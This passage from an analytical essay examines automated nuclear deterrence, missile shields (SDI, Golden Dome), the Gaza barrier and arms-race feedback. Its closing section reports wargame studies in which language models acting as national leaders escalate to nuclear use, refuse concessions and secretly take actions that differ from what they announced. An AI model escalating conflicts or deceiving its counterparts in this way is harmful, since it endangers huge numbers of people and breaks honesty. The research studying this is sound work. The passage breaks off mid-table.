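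A secure deterrent may even increase the need for ordinary forces. In 1954 the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart suggested that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the extent that it made total war less likely (French Ministry of Defence, 2013). The American political scientist Glenn Snyder developed this idea, now called the stability-instability paradox. In his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*, he wrote that the Soviets probably saw "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2010). In 1965 he argued more generally that a more stable nuclear balance makes the overall balance less stable at lower levels of violence.

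Suppose an invader would gain 5 by taking a border district and lose 100 in a nuclear war. Leaving aside its losses in ordinary fighting, it can expect to lose by invading if the chance that the war turns nuclear is above 5 per cent. When both sides' weapons are exposed to attack, each is tempted to strike first once shooting starts, and the chance might be 10 per cent. If both sides make their weapons safe from attack, the chance might fall to 2 per cent, and the invader can expect to gain. The defender then has to deter the invasion in some other way, most obviously with an army that can defeat it.

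A trusted machine could make this worse. Nobody knows exactly what would provoke a president, so a cautious rival stays well short of anything that might. If the rival knew the machine's rules and trusted it never to misfire, it could safely do anything the rules did not forbid. Keeping the rules vague or secret would restore some of that caution, but the rival might then set off the machine by mistake.

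The Cold War broadly fits Snyder's account. The two superpowers never fought each other openly on a large scale, but they armed and funded opposing sides in wars across Asia, Africa and Latin America. This does not prove that nuclear stability caused those wars, since many began as local struggles over independence or land.

Writers on the paradox most often cite the Kargil War of 1999. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian soldiers had left because of the cold. India spent about two months driving them out with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and kept its forces on its own side of the line. Hundreds of soldiers died on each side before Pakistan withdrew under American pressure.

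According to Outlook India's *Beyond a Smoking Barrel*, complacency had crept into India's intelligence agencies and defence ministry after the nuclear tests. Many people there believed that nuclear weapons and India's larger conventional forces would discourage Pakistan from crossing the line. But India had not cut its army and could send in the troops it needed.

Scholars disagree about whether Kargil illustrates the paradox. The political scientist Paul Kapur argues in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that the paradox fits American and Soviet behaviour but not South Asia. If both countries had been confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, Pakistan, with its weaker army, should have been afraid to start one, because India could have hit back with its full strength. Kapur thinks Pakistan was bold because the danger of nuclear escalation restrained India and drew in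 foreign governments that wanted to stop the fighting.

A more optimistic reading is that nuclear weapons kept the Kargil war small. Gerchicoff, writing in the *Journal of Defence Studies*, finds evidence in the fighting that the weapons made both countries cautious. This finding is compatible with either explanation of how the war started. India and Pakistan had also fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before either had the bomb, so they might have gone to war in 1999 anyway. They fought again for four days in May 2025, with aircraft, missiles and drones.

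Statistical studies of many countries have not settled the question. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely than other pairs of states to fight a major war but more likely to clash at lower levels, as Snyder would have expected. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the evidence with different methods and found no significant difference at either level. There have been very few pairs of nuclear rivals, so a few cases can change the result. But the third claim depends on small conflicts becoming rarer, so that the army has less to do, and neither study found that.

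A missile shield would not solve this problem, because it cannot stop tanks. Reagan wanted better conventional forces alongside his shield because they would make a conventional war less likely to turn nuclear and would give the Soviet Union less reason to threaten an attack. A successful shield would have increased the need for these forces, because NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly to make up for the larger Soviet armies in Europe. If nuclear weapons had become obsolete, the size of those armies would have mattered more.

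The US Army had about 780,000 soldiers in 1983 and 770,000 in 1989. It had shrunk to 479,000 by 1999, by which time the Soviet Union had collapsed and both sides had begun to negotiate cuts in their forces. Under the proposal, the army would shrink first and the rivalry would end as a result. The United States also cut its Army sharply after the Korean and Vietnam wars, but the rivalry continued both times, and the Army did not fall below its 1950 size until the rivalry was over.

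### The Gaza barrier

Israel's barrier around Gaza is a non-nuclear test of the same claim, and Israel did thin out its troops. The barrier, finished in 2021 for about $1.1 billion, ran for some 40 miles and had a 20-foot steel fence, radar, cameras, remote-controlled guns and an underground wall to block tunnels. Soldiers in control rooms watched the cameras and decided when to fire the guns, so the case is evidence about trusting technology in general more than about full automation.

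Israel's barrier on the Gaza border worked well against tunnels, the threat its designers feared most. DW reports that after a short war with Hamas in May 2021, the Israeli army concluded that the underground wall had reduced infiltration to a minimum. According to Ynetnews, the army's later investigation found that the barrier forced Hamas to look for ways to invade without tunnels, and that the army stationed fewer soldiers on the border because it trusted the barrier.

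On the morning of 7 October 2023, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, Hamas attacked above ground. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, its fighters used cheap drones to knock out cameras and guns, drove tractors through the fence and flew over it. Disabling a camera could also disable a gun, because the operator could no longer see what to shoot. According to the army's inquiry, summarised in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, about 5,500 attackers breached the fence in 114 places and crossed under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. About 1,200 people died in Israel, and the attackers took around 250 hostages.

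The division guarding the border had a little over 700 soldiers that day, according to Al Jazeera's *What Has The Report Into Israeli Military Failures On October 7 Said*, or about six for each breach if all of them had been in the right place. Ynetnews' *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through* describes one infantry company and a few tanks that had to defend a cluster of villages against 14 breaches. The investigators called the defeat "a systemic failure years in the making" and did not blame those troops.

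Accounts differ on how much of this was a failure of technology. A source familiar with the details told Israel Hayom (2025) that the drones aimed at the border defences did little damage. If that is right, the main problem was that a fence only delays attackers who have a bulldozer. For example, if they need five minutes to get through and the nearest soldiers need thirty to arrive, nobody can stop them for 25 minutes, however good the cameras are.

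The intelligence failure was probably worse. Hamas had been working on plans to defeat the Gaza division since 2016, and in 2022 Israeli military intelligence obtained one of them, which it called "Jericho Wall". In November 2025 a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman, which had reviewed 25 inquiries, listed six main causes of the disaster. Lappin reports in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* that failures of intelligence, basic assumptions and operations headed the list, along with a failure to engage with the Jericho Wall plan. The army also missed signs during the night before the attack, when nobody connected unusual activity in the air with the mobile phone SIM cards that intelligence officers had noticed.

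The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published its own findings in March 2025. It said that Israel had maintained a policy of calm while Hamas built up its forces, and had allowed Qatar to send money that Hamas diverted to its fighters (Michigan Public, 2025). Israeli officials thought Hamas was trying to stir up the West Bank rather than preparing to invade from Gaza, and they expected any major attack to come on several fronts at once. They also overestimated the barrier's strength. The army and the Shin Bet were each investigating themselves and had reason to spread the blame, but their accounts agree on most of this.

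Even with the same fence, better intelligence could have saved many lives by giving the army time to send more troops. Having more troops at the border could also have saved many lives, even with the same intelligence. The army had fewer soldiers there just when intelligence was failing, because it thought the barrier would hold. Officers who thought so also had less reason to worry about a plan to break through it. This is one of Sagan's three ways in which extra protection can backfire, where owners who feel safer take bigger risks.

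The barrier might still have been worth building, since it seems to have stopped the tunnels. Israel could have kept more soldiers behind it, but that would have given up most of the saving in troops promised in the third claim.

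## Whether the rival disarms or builds more

The proposal's last claim is that the rivalry winds down once one side has a defence system it can trust. That depends on the other side, which may decide that its weapons have become pointless or that it needs more of them. The best evidence comes from missile defence, because rivals have had more than fifty years to react to real or planned systems.

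### The security dilemma

A country that arms only to protect itself can still make its neighbours less safe. If they arm in response, everyone may end up worse off. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is mildest when countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a government can then build defences without alarming its neighbours.

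A missile shield can frighten a nuclear rival more than new missiles would, because it protects its owner from retaliation and so makes a first strike safer. Even if the owner doesn't intend to attack, the rival can't be sure of that.

Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads and wants at least 100 to reach their targets after it has suffered a first strike. If a first strike would destroy 80 per cent of them, 200 would survive, which is plenty. Now the other country builds a shield that stops 80 per cent of the warheads fired at it, so only 40 would arrive. To get back to 100, the rival needs:

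100 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2) = 2,500 warheads

Missiles take years to build, so the rival has to prepare for the shield it may face later. If it fears that the shield will eventually stop 90 per cent of warheads, it needs 5,000 to get 500 through. If it builds them and the shield stops only half, 2,500 would get through in an all-out attack, compared with 1,000 before either side built anything. A shield that works less well than the rival feared can therefore leave its owner in more danger than having no shield.

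The rival could instead hide its missiles better. If half of them, rather than a fifth, survived a first strike, 1,000 warheads would again be enough. This would be the best outcome for both countries, since well-hidden missiles don't have to be fired in a hurry. Or the rival could launch on warning, which costs little but raises the risk of war by mistake. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, by two critics of the programme, mentions reports that China is considering a higher state of alert for its long-range missiles.

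Automatic retaliation is less threatening in this respect because it does not protect its owner from a counterattack. A rival might still dislike living with such a machine, and Kahn expected the rival to rush to build its own.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, thought the United States benefited when its rival felt safe. Schelling recalls in his foreword to the essays edited by Colby and Gerson that McNamara once told senators he was pleased the Soviets were making their missiles harder to destroy. Some of them asked why he did not prefer an enemy that Americans could disarm. He answered that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they thought their own forces were vulnerable.

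Each side should therefore leave itself open to the other's retaliation, which was hard to accept. In June 1967 McNamara made the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who objected that defences saved lives and were therefore moral. By 1972 the Soviet government had changed its mind, and Schelling credits McNamara with persuading it that missile defences complemented a pre-emptive attack. Reagan used much the same argument as Kosygin's when he made the case for SDI in 1983.

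The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a protocol in 1974 cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile land launchers. Each could have a small defence, but not one that could stop the other's retaliation.

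The treaty held for thirty years, but it didn't end the arms race. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from about 15,000 warheads in 1972 to about 40,000 in 1986, according to later estimates. The United States had justified fitting several warheads to each missile partly by the need to get past Soviet defences around Moscow, and it kept doing so after the treaty limited those defences. Fear of a rival's defences is therefore only one reason to build more weapons, and countries may keep building for other reasons once that fear is gone.

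### The claim that SDI ended the Cold War

Many Americans believe that a shield, or at least the prospect of one, ended the Cold War. In the strongest version of this argument, the Soviet economy was stagnating by the 1980s and burdened by military spending. Reagan then moved the competition into sensors, computers and lasers, where the United States had its biggest lead. The Soviet Union could neither match SDI nor safely ignore it, so Gorbachev had to look for a way out of the rivalry.

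Gorbachev's behaviour supports this view. He made SDI a central issue at his summits with Reagan in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, which suggests he didn't think it harmless. Genrikh Trofimenko, a leading Russian specialist on international security, later said that 99 per cent of Russians believed the Americans had won the cold war because Reagan insisted on SDI. Trofimenko can't have measured this, but he was well placed to hear what his colleagues thought.

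The physicist Edward Teller, who had encouraged Reagan's interest in missile defence, said in an interview for Web of Stories that the Soviets at Reykjavik "were really worried about American defenses". He accepted that people could disagree about how much American technology had contributed to the end of the Cold War, but he thought its contribution was undeniably very important. He was talking about accurate weapons of all kinds, not only SDI.

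Even if this argument is right, it gives little support to relying on one trusted system. Soviet leaders would have made peace because they couldn't afford to keep competing, not because a shield had made an attack hopeless, as the United States never had a working one. Such financial pressure can work only against a poorer rival that tries to keep up.

### What Moscow did about SDI

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Podvig checked the story against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. He found little sign that Soviet planners took SDI into account before about 1985. The commission that supervised military industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, soon after Reagan's speech, but Podvig could not connect the subject of any of them with the speech. That November the Soviet Union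 broke off arms talks because of new American missiles in Europe. A year later it agreed to resume them without significantly changing its positions.

The Soviet government first responded by imitating SDI. On 15 July 1985 it approved two large research programmes, D-20 for ground-based missile defences and SK-1000 for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. They were supposed to make the technology available by 1995, in case the Soviet Union decided it needed a layered shield. Many of the projects already existed, and the arms industry probably included them to protect their funding. SK-1000 covered almost every Soviet space launcher and satellite programme, even the Mir space station.

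One of the most advanced projects was Skif, an orbital laser weapon meant to destroy satellites. Because the laser wasn't ready, engineers hurried to launch a test spacecraft without it. In February 1987 officials cancelled the onboard experiments that resembled weapons tests, probably because they had begun to worry about the effect on arms talks. The Politburo, the party's top committee, approved the launch at the last moment. On 15 May a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and by September work on the next one had stopped.

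By then the Soviet Union was concentrating on ways to defeat an American shield. Engineers studied missiles that would finish burning sooner, or spin so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. They also worked on better decoys and on warheads that would glide through the atmosphere. One design gave a heavy missile eight second stages, so that interceptors would face eight targets while the engines were still burning.

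Another programme, Kontseptsiya-R, covered weapons that could attack the shield's satellites. Soviet officials estimated it would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. Podvig warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, and SK-1000 looks especially expensive because it included many unrelated space projects. The comparison is also with Soviet defences rather than American ones. Still, Soviet leaders evidently had reason to think attacking a shield would be much cheaper than building one, so SDI would probably have failed Nitze's cost test.

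Podvig found no evidence that SDI added substantially to Soviet military spending. The most expensive projects began before SDI, and most of the others existed only on paper. Soviet officials paid little attention to moving resources into the civilian economy until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. Some American officials had hoped that a shield would persuade Moscow to stop investing in large missiles, but the Soviet Union started new programmes to help its missiles get through.

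Kataev worked with the arms industry, so his papers may reveal less about Gorbachev's private fears. Gorbachev might have worried about SDI because he feared the cost of a race he hadn't yet entered, but the claim that SDI bankrupted his country is hard to reconcile with the documents.

### From Reykjavik to the treaties

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed halving their long-range nuclear forces within five years and even eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States first agree to keep its tests of space-based defences in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, later studied memoirs and Soviet documents to learn what had gone wrong. He always felt that SDI had played some role in ending the Cold War, but according to the Potomac Institute's *It's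 Laboratory or Goodbye*, he found a history of deception, missed opportunities and misunderstandings.

People who credit SDI with ending the Cold War can point to how much Gorbachev offered at the 1986 Reykjavik summit in return for limits on it. But he withdrew his offers when Reagan wouldn't accept the limits, so SDI prevented a deal there. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders already wanted to reduce nuclear weapons and saw missile defence as an obstacle. He doesn't think they offered to give up missiles in order to stop SDI. A deal might have collapsed later anyway, since American generals and European allies were alarmed by how far Reagan had been prepared to go.

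On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, without waiting for the dispute over SDI to end. Earlier that month the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, had publicly recommended separating the two issues. Sakharov called SDI a "Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

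Podvig thinks Soviet leaders became willing to cut their missiles because they were confident they could defeat a shield. The dates fit this explanation only roughly. The Politburo had asked for ways to defeat a shield two days after Reykjavik, but the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers didn't approve the main programme until August 1987, more than five months after Gorbachev's offer. The explanation fits the Washington summit that December better, because the Soviet Union effectively stopped pressing SDI there.

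Three large treaties followed:

| Treaty | Main limits | Reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), December 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), November 1990 | For each alliance: 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters | The members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the end of 1995 |
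| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), July 1991 | For each country: 6,000 warheads, as counted by the treaty's rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Each side came down from a little over 10,000 by December 2001 |

The ABM Treaty limited defences throughout these years. When the Soviet Union signed START I, it warned that it might withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev had stopped demanding new limits on SDI, but he still wanted to keep the treaty's existing limits.

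Inspections made the reductions easier to accept. Under the INF Treaty, each side could inspect the other's missile bases, and inspectors lived outside a missile factory in each country to check what came through the gates. A government that can count its rival's missiles has less need to plan for the worst. In the earlier example, the rival built 5,000 warheads because it had to guess what it would face.

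Political change probably mattered more. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people without asking for anything in return. In 1989 he allowed the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall. The CFE Treaty and START I came after these decisions, and the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I. Most of the weapons destruction under those two treaties therefore took place after the Cold War. The INF Treaty came earlier and may have helped bring about the political change. Podvig argues that talks with the Americans gave Soviet leaders an alternative to the confrontation that their arms industry favoured.

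### Russia after the ABM Treaty

A small missile defence evidently doesn't rule out disarmament. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 and began to deploy the interceptors now in Alaska and California, but nuclear reductions continued. The American stockpile fell from about 10,000 warheads that year to 3,748 in September 2023, and in 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia complained about the interceptors but tolerated them, presumably because 44 interceptors could not stop a retaliatory strike by hundreds of warheads.

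Russia nevertheless prepared for a bigger one. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. As War on the Rocks describes them, Sarmat is a heavy missile that burns quickly and can approach the United States from the south. Avangard is a glider that can evade interceptors. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to destroy coastal cities, and an anti-missile shield could not stop it.

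A rival's response to a shield can long outlast the shield itself, as Russia's Avangard glider did. Engineers began the project in 1987, under the name Albatros, to defeat SDI. They flew the glider twice in 1990 and again in 2004, by which time Russia was presenting it as an answer to a different American shield. It entered service in 2019. Russia is also developing Yars-M, a missile whose warheads separate early, each on its own final stage. The design resembles the missile with eight second stages that Soviet engineers studied in the 1980s.

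Missile defence was not the only motive. Podvig notes that the bureau behind Albatros was the only Soviet missile design bureau without an intercontinental missile in development, and the project was its way of getting one. Sarmat replaces an old Soviet missile that Russia would have had to retire anyway. Poseidon and Burevestnik are harder to explain without missile defences, because Russia already had simpler ways to reach an undefended country.

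New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, noted that Washington had given no formal public response. The Russian foreign ministry said in a statement quoted by The Republic, an American newspaper, that both countries were "fundamentally free to choose their next steps".

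The treaty was due to expire with or without Golden Dome, because the United States and Russia had already used the only extension it allowed. Russia had also suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine and almost two years before Trump ordered the shield. But Golden Dome may make a replacement harder to negotiate, because Russia would have to accept a limit on its warheads without knowing how many the shield might one day stop.

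The United States has also lost a way to check what Russia is building. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes General Kevin Chilton, then commander of US nuclear forces, who told Congress in 2010 that without a treaty the Russians would face no limits and "we have no insight into what they're doing". The association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia could move ahead quickly in a race to add warheads to existing missiles. If Russia does add warheads, the lack of a treaty may be as much the reason as the American shield.

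### China and Golden Dome

China's stock of nuclear warheads is growing faster than any other country's. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, the Pentagon reported that it grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s by 2024, and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 600 in July.

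Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025, so it can't explain why China's nuclear arsenal grew before then. The growth seems to have slowed since. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, bringing its total to about 620. It would have to add about 76 a year to have 1,000 by the end of 2030. Golden Dome may still have had an effect, because a decision in 2025 to build more warheads might not increase the total for years.

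Earlier American defences may have contributed to the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. In the early 2000s China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, so 44 interceptors threatened its ability to retaliate far more than Russia's. But its leaders also had other reasons to build. American conventional missiles could destroy some of China's nuclear forces, and a war over Taiwan might bring China and the United States into direct conflict. China may also want an arsenal that fits its view of itself as a great power.

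China's choice of weapons gives some evidence of whether it is reacting to American missile defence. By January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields in the north, according to SIPRI findings reported in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. New silos give an attacker more targets to destroy, so China would have a reason to build them even if the United States had no shield. A weapon China tested in 2021 is better evidence of a reaction to missile defence. It went into orbit before releasing a glider, so it could approach the United States from the south, while most American defences face north.

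The official Chinese and Russian objections follow the reasoning of the ABM Treaty. In their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), the two governments called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They described a country striking first and then using missile defences to "repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability* reports that in May 2026 they called the shield "a clear threat to strategic stability".

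Some of this is propaganda. Russia has its own missile defences around Moscow, and both countries gain if Americans decide that Golden Dome is too dangerous to build. But American intelligence officials reasoned the same way about Soviet defences in the 1980s. In an estimate that Podvig quotes, they thought the Soviets would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack but would value them against a retaliatory strike weakened by a Soviet first strike.

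Golden Dome also gives America's rivals more cause for concern than earlier shields did. A Chinese analyst cited in CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* notes that it is the first to be aimed explicitly at Russia and China. Although its first stage is more modest, rivals have to plan for the full shield that Trump ordered. War on the Rocks suggests they might even attack the orbital interceptors before the system is complete. Russia and China have both demonstrated ground-launched missiles that could destroy satellites in low orbit.

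So far neither rival has disarmed in response to the shield. Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. China has refused three-way reductions since Trump's first term because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. That objection predates Golden Dome, and the shield does nothing to resolve it.

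## What happens when two automated systems face each other

A rival might also copy the machine, as Kahn expected. Each country would then depend on the other's system as well as its own. If each machine had a 1 in 100 chance of launching by mistake in a given decade, and the other retaliated as its rules require, the chance of a nuclear war would be about 2 in 100. This estimate assumes that the machines don't affect each other until one of them fires. If each reacts to what the other is doing, a small disturbance can grow before anyone has attacked.

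### Reciprocal fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may guess that the burglar thinks so. Either might fire in self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

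Suppose two governments each start with a 4 per cent suspicion that the other is planning an attack. Each also knows that a frightened rival is more dangerous, so it adds a fraction k of the rival's fear to its own. If both end up with the same estimate p, then

p = 0.04 + k × p, which gives p = 0.04 ÷ (1 − k)

Both estimates settle at 8 per cent when k is 0.5 and at 40 per cent when k is 0.9. In the earlier example with exposed weapons, striking first looked better than waiting once the estimate passed 20 per cent. With k at 0.9, both governments might therefore strike, although neither wanted a war and the original suspicion was far too small to start one.

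Schelling found it surprisingly hard to show how fear of a surprise attack could make two perfectly rational players each more likely to strike first. It was easier when he gave each side an imperfect warning system that might order an attack by mistake. Designers can build the same feedback loop into the rules of automated systems, even though machines don't feel fear. If one country sets its machine to launch on weaker evidence because the other's machine is quick to launch, the other country has a reason to do the same.

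### Alerts that set off alerts

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that American and Soviet sensors watched the other side's forces so closely that the two warning systems had in effect become one. If Soviet submarines left port in unusual numbers, for example, American commanders would soon know and might disperse their bombers as a precaution. Soviet commanders would see this and take precautions of their own. Each side could mistake the other's defensive steps for preparation for an attack.

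Let r be the chance that one alert provokes another. A first alert leads to a second with probability r, to a third with probability r², and so on, so the average number of alerts is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is the chance that each alert triggers another, a chain averages 2 alerts when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If somebody launched at the sixth alert, about 3 per cent of chains would reach that point when r is 0.5, and 59 per cent when r is 0.9. In a real crisis, r would change. It might rise as people grew more alarmed, or fall once there were no forces left to alert.

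Most chains of alerts stay short if at least one country usually waits. If one country answers 90 per cent of alerts and the other only 20 per cent, a chain that the first country starts will have about 1.5 alerts on average, compared with 10 if both answered 90 per cent.

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Brezhnev warned that he might send Soviet troops to Egypt. The United States responded by putting its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces, on higher alert. According to Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who was at the Politburo's meeting the next day, some members wanted to mobilise in reply. Brezhnev suggested not responding, and the others eventually agreed.

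Whether two machines would behave like this depends on what triggers them. By most accounts, Perimeter required nuclear explosions before it would launch, so an alert in one such system would not trigger the other. Machines that launched on warning would be much more closely linked. Lowther and McGiffin's system might start a chain of reactions in another way, because the president would tell the adversary when he switched it to automatic, and a rival with a similar machine might feel that it had to switch its own.

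### The flash crash

Brezhnev's colleagues had hours to argue, but two automated systems could exchange a series of alerts before anyone had time to suggest doing nothing. Suppose people take ten minutes to answer each alert and machines take one second. A chain of ten alerts, each answering the one before, would take an hour and a half between people and nine seconds between machines.

Financial markets have already had an accident at this speed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 600 points in five minutes and recovered most of them within another twenty. American regulators traced the crash to a program selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of the market, for an investment fund. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and traded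 them among themselves, and the extra volume made the first program sell faster. Then an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price stopped falling.

Each trading program did roughly what its owner had asked, and testing any one of them alone would probably not have revealed the problem. The same may be true of two deterrents built in secret by rival countries. But the exchange could stop all the traders at once, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades afterwards, whereas no referee can stop two nuclear powers or undo their attacks.

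Other differences suggest that the comparison is too pessimistic. Thousands of trading programs interact all day, while two deterrents would rarely have anything to react to, and their owners could delay their responses. The cause of the crash is also disputed. The exchange that traded the contracts denied that the fund's sales were to blame, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with placing fake orders that they said had contributed. The crash shows that programs can fail together very quickly, but it can't be used to estimate how often two military systems would.

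### RAND's wargame

Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues explored the military version in a wargame for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They set it in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. The conflict was conventional, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Players chose different levels of automation for their systems and used those settings to show resolve.

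The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only other robots, without anyone much caring, but the fighting in the game killed people. "It was a different game after that", Wong recalled in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). She said the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The researchers attributed the unintended escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems.

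The players had in effect given up their ability to back down by giving their weapons more freedom, and this made the fighting harder to stop. The researchers concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because sinking a crewed ship kills people whose country will want to avenge them. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

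This was one exploratory game, and no second group played the same crisis with ordinary weapons, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from automation. The weapons were also imaginary, so they behaved as the designers and players thought such weapons would. The game is good evidence that intelligent people can overlook this danger until they are in the middle of it, but weak evidence about how often it would occur.

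### Language models as leaders

Researchers have since used actual AI systems as the players, usually language models of the kind behind chatbots. In the best-known early experiment, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five models ran eight imaginary countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases the game ended in nuclear use. The escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern.

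*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behaviour. But an earlier version of the paper stressed considerable agreement between the two groups, so the gap was not enormous.

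*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of models playing against each other. Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

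The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model ever made any of the eight concessions available to it. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The three games in which a model played a copy of itself come closest to the situation where a rival builds the same machine. Claude against Claude reached the nuclear part of the scale by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Payne noted that each copy had believed the other's threats, and he thought this had made both more aggressive. Gemini against Gemini went nuclear on the first turn. GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Identical machines can evidently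 either escalate quickly or hold back, but each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed, so the results can't show which behaviour is typical of a model.

Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being more severe than the model had chosen, and only the model that made the move was told it was a mistake. At 10 per cent, a side that made ten such moves would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Two of the three all-out wars resulted from accidents that escalated less extreme actions GPT-5.2 had chosen. GPT-5.2 could have avoided the risk of these accidents only by not choosing a nuclear action.

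The rules account for some of the aggression. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model that made concessions would tend to lose, and had no citizens whose lives it could save by conceding. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. People have done badly in wargames too. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its participants.

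### How far the results depend on the test

Two later experiments included GPT-5.2, so we can compare how the same model behaved under different rules. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models one move in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose among fixed answers to 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

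| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long crisis with no deadline | 17 per cent of games |
| Payne | A crisis with a deadline | Every game |
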